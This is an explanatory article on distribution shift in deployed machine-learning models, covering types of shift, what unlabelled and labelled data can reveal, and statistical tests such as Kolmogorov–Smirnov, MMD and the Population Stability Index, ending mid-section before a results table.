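# Detecting a distribution shift and identifying its type in deployed machine-learning systems

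## What is a distribution shift, and what does it mean to characterise one?

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data the model receives in use. Each data point pairs an input X, such as an X-ray image or a customer's purchase history, with a label Y, the correct answer that the model should predict. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposes a formal definition, in which a shift exists when the joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of each combination of input and label, differs between training and test. For a system already in service, the comparison is between the data on which it last performed acceptably and the data arriving now.

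Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, experienced a sharp distribution shift in March 2020. Its shoppers collect customers' online orders from ordinary stores, so the company relies on a model that predicts whether a given item will be on a given store's shelves. When the coronavirus pandemic began, customers stockpiled toilet paper, wipes and eggs. According to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), the metric engineers used to judge the predictions fell from 93% to 61%. They retrained the model on at most ten days of shoppers' "found" and "not found" reports, instead of several weeks' worth, and rescored items every hour instead of every three. By June the metric was back to about 85%. Instacart later also blamed disrupted supply chains and labour shortages, which made stock levels change faster than the model could adapt.

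A validation result is an average over a particular mix of cases, so it stops applying when that mix changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that developers often assume training, testing and run-time data all come from one distribution. If the data do, the average loss on a held-out test set estimates the expected loss in deployment, E[ℓ(f(X),Y)], where f is the model, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and the expectation is taken over P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. When P(X,Y) changes, the old estimate still describes the population the test set came from rather than the one the model now serves.

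Suppose a camera system recognises pedestrians correctly in 95% of daytime images and 70% of night-time images, and that 90% of its test images show daytime. Its test accuracy is 92.5%. On a vehicle that drives half its hours in the dark, its accuracy falls to 82.5%, although its accuracy in each condition hasn't changed. An ML system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources.

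### Two factorisations and the types of shift

To say what changed, one has to take the joint distribution apart, and probability theory allows two ways of doing it:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The upper line describes drawing an input and then its label, and the lower line describes drawing a class and then an input from that class. The two are algebraically equal, but which one feels natural depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Moreno-Torres and colleagues put credit-card fraud under the upper line, because the card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and medical diagnosis under the lower, because the disease produces the symptoms. The common types of shift are defined by assuming that one factor in a line changed and the other did not.

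In a **covariate shift**, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. In the camera system, for example, images taken at midnight are darker, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. The shift can make a model less accurate unless the model has learned the relation between inputs and labels perfectly everywhere. In practice, a model learns that relation badly where training examples were scarce, so it makes more errors when such inputs become common. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes this mechanism.

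In a **label shift**, called prevalence shift in medicine, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. For example, a model might predict influenza (Y) from symptoms (X). Flu causes the same symptoms in every season, but the share of patients who have it changes. Suppose a combination of fever and cough is nine times as common among patients with flu as among the rest. In a winter clinic where half the patients have flu, a patient with those symptoms has a 90% chance of having it. In summer, when one patient in ten has flu, Bayes' rule gives 50% for the same symptoms. The change in P(Y) has therefore changed P(Y|X) too, and a model that still reports 90% will be badly overconfident.

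**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X) that goes beyond such a by-product, so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives as examples job titles, the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, and the names of soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States. A health authority that lowered the blood-pressure threshold for hypertension would cause a concept shift immediately, without any change in the patients.

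A **mixed shift** combines types, most often a change in class frequencies with a change in how the inputs look. González and colleagues imagine a system that tracks the share of favourable tweets about a politician. Tweets got longer after Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017, and over the same period the share of favourable tweets might have changed independently as opinions of the politician shifted.

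| Type | Inputs, P(X) | Class frequencies, P(Y) | Labels given inputs | Inputs given the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | may change | **stays the same** | usually changes |
| Label shift | usually changes | changes | usually changes | **stays the same** |
| Concept shift | may change | may change | changes | usually changes |
| Mixed shift | usually changes | usually changes | may change | usually changes |

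Most of the quantities in the table change under most types of shift. A covariate or label shift is identified by the one quantity that stays the same, and it is hard to establish from data that something has not changed. González and colleagues concede that the assumption behind label shift, an unchanging P(X|Y), is difficult to fulfil or verify in practice.

The Instacart case does not fit any single row. Instacart recorded a spike in orders cancelled because goods were out of stock, so class frequencies had changed. Customers were ordering different things, which probably changed the inputs. An item with a given sales history was also presumably less likely to be in stock than an item with the same history had been in February, which would be concept shift. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors of a factorisation change, because they considered such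 cases rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. The claim about rarity is harder to accept than the one about difficulty, because real shifts often involve several changes at once.

### Names that do not agree

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found some in which P(Y|X) stays fixed, one in which it changes, and one paper that gives two non-equivalent definitions. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift", "class-prior change", "global drift" and several other names listed by González and colleagues. "Concept drift" can mean a change in P(Y|X) or any shift at all.

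Sometimes the mathematical definitions conflict. In the background section of *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) define label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) preserved. The flu example would not count as label shift under that definition, because the probability of flu given the symptoms dropped from 90% to 50%. But they created the label shifts in their experiments by resampling test images according to the label, which keeps P(X|Y) fixed, as the standard definition requires. Their results therefore apply to label shift in the standard sense.

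A shift can also be both a covariate shift and a label shift. If the input determines the label, as a clearly written digit does, then making zeros more common changes P(X) and P(Y) but leaves P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) unchanged. A shift therefore does not always have a single type, even when the distributions before and after it are known exactly. González and colleagues avoid this overlap by requiring P(X|Y) to change in a covariate shift.

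### Four questions about a shift

An operator looking at new data can ask whether anything has changed, whether the change is harmful, which part of the distribution changed, and what caused it. Detection addresses only the first question, and characterisation addresses the last two. Whether the change is harmful is a separate question, but people often confuse it with detection because they assume that a large change must be harmful.

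That assumption fails easily. In one experiment in *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of detection methods, a classifier had to recognise objects photographed from different angles. When the reference and new images came from different ranges of angles, the test correctly reported a shift, but the classifier's performance did not drop. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers watch for drift in the inputs as a stand-in for lost performance, although the two correlate only weakly. A failed join that blanks out a whole group of columns may do little damage, while even a short delay in refreshing one important column may do a lot.

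Each question is harder than the one before because it requires something more. Detecting a change in the inputs requires old and new inputs. Measuring harm also requires labels for the new inputs, or an assumption that replaces them. Identifying which part of the distribution changed requires labels or assumptions too, since inputs alone cannot show every change. For example, if the correct label for every cat picture changed to "dog" but the pictures stayed the same, comparing pictures would not reveal the change. The cause usually lies outside the model's data. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) observes that statistical drift tests often cannot distinguish a parsing error from a seasonal change. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the software or the season.

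Few operators get labels quickly, but those who do can see the harm first and then work back to the shift. Instacart's engineers did this because shoppers reported within hours or days whether an item was in stock.

### What a monitor has to work with

Every detection method needs **reference data** to compare new data against. Leest and colleagues compare each day's or week's batch with held-out test data, or with data from an earlier period in which the model performed acceptably. The choice of reference data determines what counts as a change, so a shop that uses data from July will find a shift every December.

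Labels for the new batch are often late or absent. Leest and colleagues give the examples of a bank that may confirm a fraud only after a customer complains or a chargeback arrives, a subscription service that learns a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a loan that defaults months after the lending decision. While waiting for labels, the operator has little besides the inputs and predictions.

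A **false alarm** is an alarm raised when nothing relevant has changed. An operator who tests once a day with a false alarm rate of 5% should expect about 18 false alarms a year from a stable system, and staff who investigate them learn to ignore the monitor.

The **power** of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when a shift has occurred. Power grows with the size of the shift and the number of samples, and it depends heavily on what the test compares. Roschewitz and colleagues simulated changes of scanner in a mammography dataset and gave each detector 250 examinations. The detector that compared the diagnostic model's outputs detected 25% of the changes. Detectors that compared image features detected at least 80%, apart from one whose image encoder had random weights. When the class frequencies changed instead, comparing outputs worked better. The absence of an alarm is therefore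 weak evidence of stability unless one knows the test's power against the shift in question.

**Calibration** is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the patients to whom a model gives a 90% chance of flu should have it. Calibration depends on both the model and the population. The winter flu model was perfectly calibrated in winter, but González and colleagues note that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated for two samples whose class frequencies differ.

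### The two positions

Some researchers and engineers treat noticing a shift as the practical priority. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) is close to this view. It calls detecting possibly harmful changes crucial, and it combines several detectors because the type of shift is unknown in real settings. The argument is that an unnoticed shift does damage for as long as it lasts, whereas an alarm lets people investigate, fall back on an older procedure or collect fresh labels, none of which requires knowing the shift's type. Instacart's engineers saw a number fall and retrained on recent data, and neither account of the episode suggests that they first worked out which factor of P(X,Y) had changed.

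The opposing view is that detection is not enough, because the remedy depends on the type of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues argue this most directly: a correction designed for label shift assumes that no other shift is present, and applying it to a covariate shift may drastically degrade the model's calibration. This is dangerous because a new scanner and a rise in disease can alter the model's outputs in similar ways, so the wrong correction may look like the obvious one. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) argues that formal tests for separate kinds of shift show how to adapt a model as well as whether to. Leest and colleagues want the affected table repaired when the fault lies in the data pipeline, while a changed population may call for retraining or recalibration.

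The positions differ mainly on what should happen after a shift is detected, since nobody can diagnose a shift that has gone unnoticed. The right response depends largely on whether a general remedy is available, such as retraining on plentiful new labels, and whether a diagnosis made from the available data is reliable enough to improve on that remedy. There is little evidence from working systems on either question. Naveed and colleagues' review includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had offline or controlled tests, and nine had an evaluation in live production.

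## What can unlabelled data reveal about a shift?

Unlabelled data are the inputs a model has received since deployment and anything computed from them, such as its predictions. With enough of these data, an operator can in principle detect any change in P(X). In the doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, which can be detected from inputs alone, from concept shift, which requires labels to recognise.

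Finding that the inputs have changed still leaves open which type of shift changed them and whether the model got worse.

### One change in the inputs, three explanations

Suppose a clinic records a single finding X for each patient, either present or absent. Half the patients are sick. X is present in 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so 60% of all patients have it. The clinic's model predicts sickness whenever X is present. It misses the 5% of patients who are sick without X and wrongly flags the 15% who are healthy with X, so its error rate is 20%.

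Some months later, 78% of patients have the finding. Nobody has confirmed any diagnoses yet.

The disease may have become more common, with its effect on the finding unchanged. That is a label shift, and the new share of sick patients, π, has to satisfy

0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.78

which gives π = 80%. The model now misses a tenth of the sick, who make up 8% of all patients, and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy, who make up 6%. Its error has fallen to 14%.

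Under a covariate shift, the probability of sickness given the finding does not change. In the old data, it was 45/60, or 75%, for patients with the finding and 5/40, or 12.5%, for patients without it. The new share of sick patients is therefore 0.78 × 75% + 0.22 × 12.5% = 61.25%. The model is wrong about 25% of the patients with the finding and 12.5% of those without it, so its error has risen to 22.25%.

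In both cases, the unlabelled data are the same list of patients, 78% of whom have the finding. A longer list would only make the 78% estimate more precise.

Other explanations fit as well. A second, harmless illness might have started to cause the same finding, so that 66% of healthy patients now have it instead of 30%. If half the patients are still sick, the overall share is again 78%, but the error is 38%. This is a concept shift that also changes the inputs.

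| | Patients with the finding | Patients who are sick | Sick, among those with the finding | Sick, among those without it | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60% | 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Label shift | 78% | 80% | 92.3% | 36.4% | 14% |
| Covariate shift | 78% | 61.25% | 75% | 12.5% | 22.25% |
| Second illness | 78% | 50% | 57.7% | 22.7% | 38% |

If the label shift is real, more than a third of the patients whom the model clears are sick. The clinic would probably want to retest them, even though the model's overall error has fallen.

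Knowledge from outside the data can narrow the choice. Under the rule in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the clinic should assume label shift if the finding is a symptom of the disease, such as a fever, and covariate shift if it is a cause, such as smoking. But the second illness is still possible when the finding is a symptom, so knowing the direction of cause is not enough to identify the type of shift.

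Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an explanation. If the share of patients with the finding had risen to 95%, label shift alone could not explain it, because even among sick patients only 90% have the finding. The clinic could never rule out covariate shift from unlabelled data, because any share of patients with the finding is compatible with an unchanged P(Y|X).

### Why no estimator avoids the problem

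The clinic's difficulty is general. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider an operator with unlimited data, who knows exactly both the reference distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs. They prove (Proposition 1) that the operator can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if those two distributions, combined with the assumptions about the shift, leave a single possible P(Y|X) for the new data.

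One direction of the proof is simple. If only one P(Y|X) is possible, the operator can calculate the classifier's probability of error on each input and average these probabilities over the new inputs.

For the other direction, suppose two versions of P(Y|X) both fit what the operator knows but disagree about some inputs that occur. In a problem with two classes, a classifier could predict, on each disputed input, the class that the first version makes less likely than the second does. Its error would be higher if the first version were true than if the second were. Since what the operator knows fits both versions, it cannot determine the error.

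It follows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). If two shifts give a method the same inputs but lead to different error rates, its estimate will be the same for both and therefore wrong for at least one.

Assumptions restore the answer. If the operator is willing to assume a covariate shift or a label shift, **importance weighting** gives the new error. It reweights the labelled reference cases so that they resemble the deployment data:

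new error = average over reference cases of w × (1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right)

The weight w is the new probability of the case's input divided by the old one under covariate shift, and the same ratio for the case's class under label shift. In the clinic, under covariate shift, patients with the finding have a weight of 78/60 = 1.3 and patients without it 22/40 = 0.55, so the error is 1.3 × 15% + 0.55 × 5% = 22.25%. Under label shift, sick patients have a weight of 1.6 and healthy ones 0.4, so the error is 1.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 14%. Each calculation is correct under its own assumption, but the clinic cannot tell from its unlabelled records which assumption holds.

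Garg and colleagues give a similar example in which the inputs of each class follow a bell curve and the mixture of the two curves changes. Their claim that the label-shift error and the covariate-shift error differ for every classifier is slightly too strong, because both assumptions give the same error when the two classes are equally common at the start and the classifier puts its cut-off midway between the curves. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ, and the clinic's model is one. But the exception suggests that a particular model's accuracy may be easier to determine than the general result implies.

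Estimation can still be useful despite this result. Garg and colleagues propose an estimator based on the model's confidence that does well on many benchmarks, though they acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) shows that the new distribution can be identified even when labels and inputs shift together, provided that only a few input features are involved in the shift and the remaining ones distinguish the possibilities well enough. Both methods depend on assumptions about the shift that the unlabelled data can't confirm.

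### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

The clinic could detect the previous shifts from unlabelled data, but some shifts leave that data unchanged. Suppose doctors narrow the definition of the disease, so that 40% of patients with the finding count as sick instead of 75%, and nothing else changes. The share of patients with the finding stays at 60%, but the model's error rises from 20% to 41%.

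No label-free monitor can detect a shift that leaves P(X) unchanged. Everything such a monitor computes is a function g(X) of the inputs, such as the model's prediction, its confidence, or the disagreement between several models. If g is fixed and P(X) has not changed, the distribution of g(X) has not changed either, so the monitor will raise alarms exactly as often as it would have without the shift. Chen and colleagues point out that a label-free estimator of the performance change should likewise return zero when the input distribution has not changed, however much accuracy has been lost.

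Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues demonstrated this in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), using a label-free detector they had built for models that classify rows of a table. On ten datasets, they left the inputs of the test batch unchanged and swapped the class labels by a fixed scheme, so that every case of one class counted as another. They scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random shifted batch as more suspicious than a random unshifted one, for which random guessing would score 0.5.

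On nine of the ten datasets, the detector's score stayed within 0.03 of its score with no shift, while the model's accuracy fell by between 52 and 98 percentage points. On the tenth, Covertype, the detector's score rose from 0.57 to 0.79. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this rise to their sampling, which drew cases by class. After the relabelling, this slightly altered the mix of inputs, and the detector picked up that change.

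They also changed the class frequencies while keeping each class's inputs as they were. These label shifts barely affected accuracy, but the detector now scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven of the ten datasets. It had missed other changes that severely degraded the model.

It also missed the label shift on two datasets, Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, where the classes have very similar inputs. A label shift changes the distribution of inputs only to the extent that the classes' inputs differ. In the clinic example, if 90% of sick patients and 88% of healthy patients had the finding, a rise in the share of sick patients from 50% to 80% would raise the share with the finding only from 89% to 89.6%.

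Two other experiments had the same result. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) pooled predicted error scores over 10,000 small photographs. The pooled score had an AUROC of 0.955 for detecting artificial corruption of the images, but exactly 0.500, which is chance level, for detecting relabelling of unchanged images. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) ran four label-free monitors on 1.37 million consumer loans and found that altering only the relation between inputs and outcomes left all their readings exactly the same.

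These results were inevitable because the monitors never received the altered labels. They are best read as checks that the software implements the mathematics correctly. They don't show how often concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged in practice, and swapping all the class labels is far more drastic than most real changes.

### Where the blind spot matters

How often P(Y|X) changes probably depends on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that changes in P(X) are the main kind of shift in computer vision, because people label images consistently, whereas changes in P(Y|X) are common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders. A table of customers or patients leaves out most of what determines the outcome. When one of the omitted factors changes, the recorded columns can look the same even though their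 relation to the outcome has changed. Mougan Navarro gives the example of a city-centre flat whose price may have dropped during the COVID-19 pandemic although the flat had not changed. A column recording demand for city-centre housing could have shown that shift in the inputs.

Shifts in fraud are harder to detect with an input monitor, which is weakest against attackers who deliberately keep the inputs the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes such attackers, who change how they commit fraud while preserving the statistical profile of legitimate transactions.

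Missing labels limit both diagnosis and detection. Naming a shift's type from unlabelled data requires an assumption, and the clinic's error could be 14% or 38% depending on which assumption is true. Some shifts also go undetected without labels, including some of the most damaging. If a shift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, an operator can't detect it from unlabelled data, and so won't know to apply a general remedy or look for a diagnosis.

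Operators benefit from knowing, before any alarm, which types of shift their system is prone to. The operator of a camera system who expects new lighting and new lenses can learn a lot by monitoring the inputs, but a bank that expects fraudsters to adapt needs a supply of labels, which a more sensitive test on the inputs can't replace.

### What a small labelled sample adds

Labels for a few new cases can help distinguish the possible causes of a shift. If the clinic confirms the diagnoses of 100 randomly chosen patients after the share with the finding rises to 78%, it should expect about 80 to be sick under label shift, 61 under covariate shift and 50 if a second illness is responsible. Chance would typically change these counts by four or five, so label shift is easy to tell from the other two. Those two are closer in the number of sick patients, but the clinic should also expect about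 22 errors under covariate shift and 38 with a second illness. If doctors had instead narrowed the definition of the disease, the clinic would find about 41 errors among 100 labelled patients, up from 20.

In this example, establishing that the covariate shift did any harm takes many more labels than telling the candidate types apart. The clinic needs roughly 2,000 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in error from 20% to 22.25%, with a 5% false alarm rate. Telling the types apart takes fewer partly because the example allows only three explanations, and a real operator can seldom be sure of having listed them all.

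An operator can get a more precise estimate of performance from the same number of labels by choosing which cases to label. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines two established ways of doing this. Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups and samples from each group. Importance sampling selects more of the cases that most affect the estimate, then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

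The labels also have to be analysed together with the inputs. Oda (2026) observes in *What Changed?* that detectors that track only a model's errors attribute every alarm to concept shift, even when only P(X) has changed. The clinic's covariate shift would mislead such a detector, because the error rises even though the relationship between the finding and the label is unchanged. The test for concept shift in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares inputs and labels jointly before and after a suspected shift, but it too isolates concept shift only if the distribution of inputs is assumed to have stayed the same. Comparing labels among patients with the same finding avoids that assumption, but it splits a small sample into smaller ones.

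In many systems, labels are hard to get. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Solozobov reports that labels usually take 30 to 180 days to arrive for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, and that suspicious-activity cases in money laundering can take years to resolve.

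Partial outcomes can give earlier warning than full ones. Sanderink studied a model that ranks up to 100 American stocks by expected return. The model's pooled uncertainty about individual stocks distinguished its bad days from its good ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, while an index built from realised returns reached 0.72. A monitor that used returns from only part of the forecasting period gave a warning a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of the full results. These figures come from historical simulations of one model, in a market where the inputs were probably changing too.

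Labels that arrive without being requested may also be unrepresentative, a problem Mougan Navarro notes for data collected after deployment. A lender, for example, sees whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. If the relation between income and default changes mainly among rejected applicants, the lender's labels will not show the change, however many it collects.

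## How do tests on batches of data detect a shift?

Most monitors that work without labels use a two-sample test, which compares two sets of data and estimates how easily chance alone could have produced the difference between them. One set is the reference data and the other is a batch of recent inputs. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference batch and a recent batch.
2. Reduce each input to a few numbers.
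3. Run a two-sample test on those numbers.
4. If there are several tests, correct for how many there are.
5. Raise an alarm if the corrected result is significant.

### Preparing the batches

The reference batch should be data that the model did not train on. Models tend to be more confident about their own training examples, so a monitor that compared new predictions with predictions on the training data would report a shift even if the data had not changed. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton fitted their dimensionality reductions to training data and ran the tests on separate validation data.

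The standard thresholds also assume that the inputs in a batch are independent. A hundred consecutive frames from a parked car's camera are nearly identical, so a test that treats them as a hundred independent inputs will raise false alarms.

Reducing the number of dimensions before testing matters most for images. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph contains 3,072 numbers, and most tests lose power when comparing that many. Principal components analysis reduces them by keeping the combinations of pixels that vary most. Tests can also compare the outputs of the deployed model or the compressed data from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input. A table with a dozen columns may need no reduction.

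Every dimensionality reduction maps many different inputs to the same values, so some shifts can't be detected in the reduced data. Rabanser and colleagues accept this limitation and speculate that such shifts are very unlikely unless an adversary constructs them.

### Comparing one number at a time

The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov test** compares a single continuous quantity, such as patients' ages. For every value z, it takes the share of each batch at or below z. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares:

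D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 40% of the reference patients and 55% of the recent ones are 50 or younger, and this is the largest gap at any age, so D is 0.15. For batches of n and m patients, the result is significant at the 5% level if D exceeds roughly 1.36 × √((n + m)/nm). That threshold is 0.19 with 100 patients in each batch, so the test raises no alarm, but it falls to 0.061 with 1,000 in each, and the same gap then raises an alarm.

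The test is poor at detecting changes that affect few cases, however extreme. If a software error recorded 5% of patients as 999 years old, D would be only about 0.05. The test would need about 1,500 patients in each batch to detect the error, whereas a person looking at the column would see it immediately.

For categories, the usual choice is the **chi-squared test**. It compares the count in each category with the count one would expect if both batches had the same proportions:

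X² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

In the clinic example, the model flagged 60% of patients before a change and 78% after it. With 100 patients in each batch, the expected counts if there were no shift are 69 flagged and 31 cleared per batch. X² is 7.6, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for two categories. With 50 patients in each batch and the same percentages, X² is 3.79, so the monitor raises no alarm. The test also can't detect changes within a category. If the flagged patients became much older but their number stayed the same, X² would not change.

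An operator with several numbers per input can test each one separately, but more tests make a false alarm more likely. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. The **Bonferroni correction** divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 32 must be significant at the 0.16% level. For two batches of 100 inputs, this raises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold from 0.19 to 0.27. The correction is valid whether or not the tests are independent, but it is stricter than necessary when the numbers are strongly related.

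Testing each feature separately can't detect a change in how the features are related. Suppose older patients have high blood pressure and younger ones low in the reference data, but the reverse is true in the recent batch. The distributions of age and blood pressure are each the same as before, so neither test has a difference to detect.

### Comparing all the numbers together

**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) can detect that reversal. It relies on a kernel, a function k(a,b) that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones, with σ setting how fast it falls. In the form given by *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), with the letters adapted,

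MMD² = E[k(X,X′)] − 2E[k(X,Z)] + E[k(Z,Z′)]

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, and Z and Z′ are independent draws from the new one. The formula adds the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. If the average similarity is 0.50 within the reference batch, 0.52 within the new batch and 0.45 between them, MMD² is 0.12.

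To find out whether 0.12 is large, the operator pools the two batches, then repeatedly splits the pool at random into two groups and recomputes the value. The original 0.12 is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of the recomputed values.

With a suitable kernel, including the one above, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data the test can detect any change in the numbers it compares. It may need a lot of data, however. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, show that such tests lose power as the number of dimensions rises, if the difference between the distributions stays comparable. The computation also grows quickly with batch size, because the formula uses every pair of inputs. Two batches of 1,000 make about two million pairs, and two batches of 10,000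 make about 200 million.

An operator can test for a shift by training a **domain classifier** to tell old inputs from new ones. The operator labels each input "old" or "new", trains the classifier on half the data, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy will be near 50%. On 100 held-out inputs, 59 correct answers are enough for significance at the 5% level.

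Lopez-Paz and Oquab's *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) recommends this approach because it is easy to implement and the classifier learns its own reduction instead of needing a separate step. The operator can also inspect the inputs that the classifier most confidently labels "new".

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that inputs used to train a domain classifier cannot be used in the test itself, which makes the method a poor fit for small samples, and that counting the classifier's right and wrong answers reduces the test's power. The classifier also misses any difference it fails to learn, so a null result may reflect a weak network.

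### Testing the model's own outputs

The deployed model also reduces each input to a prediction. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proposed running the two-sample test on these predictions, a method it called **black-box shift detection**. In its hypothetical example, a pneumonia model trained in August flags about 0.1% of chest X-rays for several months and then 5% in January. Since the model is the same, the X-rays it receives must have changed.

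They prove that under label shift the distribution of predicted classes changes if and only if the class frequencies do. The argument is short. Under label shift, the inputs of each class look as they did before, so the probability p(ŷ|y) that the model predicts class ŷ for a case of class y is also unchanged. The new predictions therefore follow

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y)

where the sum runs over the classes y and q(y) is the new frequency of each. In the clinic, the share of patients flagged is 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π), where π is the share who are sick. Because 0.9 and 0.3 differ, every value of π gives a different share of flags. A model that flagged sick and healthy patients equally often would flag the same share whatever the prevalence, so the theorem excludes such models. In general, it requires that the model's confusion matrix, the table of predicted against true classes, be invertible. It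 also requires that every class in the new data occur in the reference data.

The model need not be accurate or calibrated, although a better model gives the test more power. In experiments with handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues found that testing the model's predictions worked better than kernel tests on the images and nearly as well as an ideal test that used the true labels.

There is no such guarantee outside label shift. In Roschewitz and colleagues' mammography simulations, tests that compared the model's outputs missed most changes of scanner, while tests on image features usually detected them.

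### Why significance is not importance

A result is significant if chance would rarely produce so large a difference. The smallest difference that counts as significant depends on the batch size. The table shows this for two equal batches and a false alarm rate of 5%. Its last column gives the **Population Stability Index**, a measure popular in industry, for data in ten categories.

| Inputs in each batch | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance needed for an alarm | Population Stability Index needed for an alarm |
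|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.0034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 0.000034 |

With a million patients in each batch, the test raises an alarm if the share aged 50 or under moves from 40% to 40.2%. With 100 in each, it misses a move from 40% to 55%. *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing* (2025) discusses the first case as the "vanishing p-value problem" and concludes that it makes hypothesis testing worthless for many applications with big data. That conclusion is too strong, because the distance D is still informative when the p-value is not. An operator with large batches can set a minimum D for an alarm as well as a significance level. However, D measures how far the inputs have moved, not how much the model's performance has declined.

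Many companies already use a fixed minimum. The Population Stability Index is

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j)

where p_j and q_j are the shares of the two batches in category j. By convention, a value below 0.10 means little change, and 0.25 or more means a significant change that requires action. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that these cut-offs have no statistical justification, because their error rates depend on the batch sizes and the number of categories. When nothing has changed, PSI × nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are categories. For ten categories and two batches of 100, it follows that the index will reach 0.25 by chance about 19% of the time.

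Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated this on a table of census records with 14 columns, using a cut-off of 0.2. Over 30 days of unchanged data, batches of 50 records set off the index every day, batches of 150 on about 12 days and batches of 300 on none. (The study's figures for other tests are harder to use. Its text reports that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms, but its tables give identical counts with and without the correction.)

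Ba also notes that operators using the corrected formula can easily make the mistake of treating the reference batch as exact. If that batch is only as large as the recent one, this raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31% with five categories.

It is better to choose the batch size based on the smallest shift that would matter. The clinic needs about 100 patients in each batch for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of patients flagged from 60% to 78%. It needs about 440 for the same chance of detecting a rise half as large, to 69%.

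### The founding comparison

Rabanser and colleagues were the first to compare these methods systematically on images. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. They altered the test images in ten ways, including noise, rotation and zoom, adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, and the removal of images of one class. Most of the alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. Each method then compared 10 to 10,000 altered images with unaltered ones, at a 5% significance level and over five random splits of the data.

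The table gives the share of simulated shifts that the main methods detected. Softmax outputs are the probabilities that a classifier assigns to each class.

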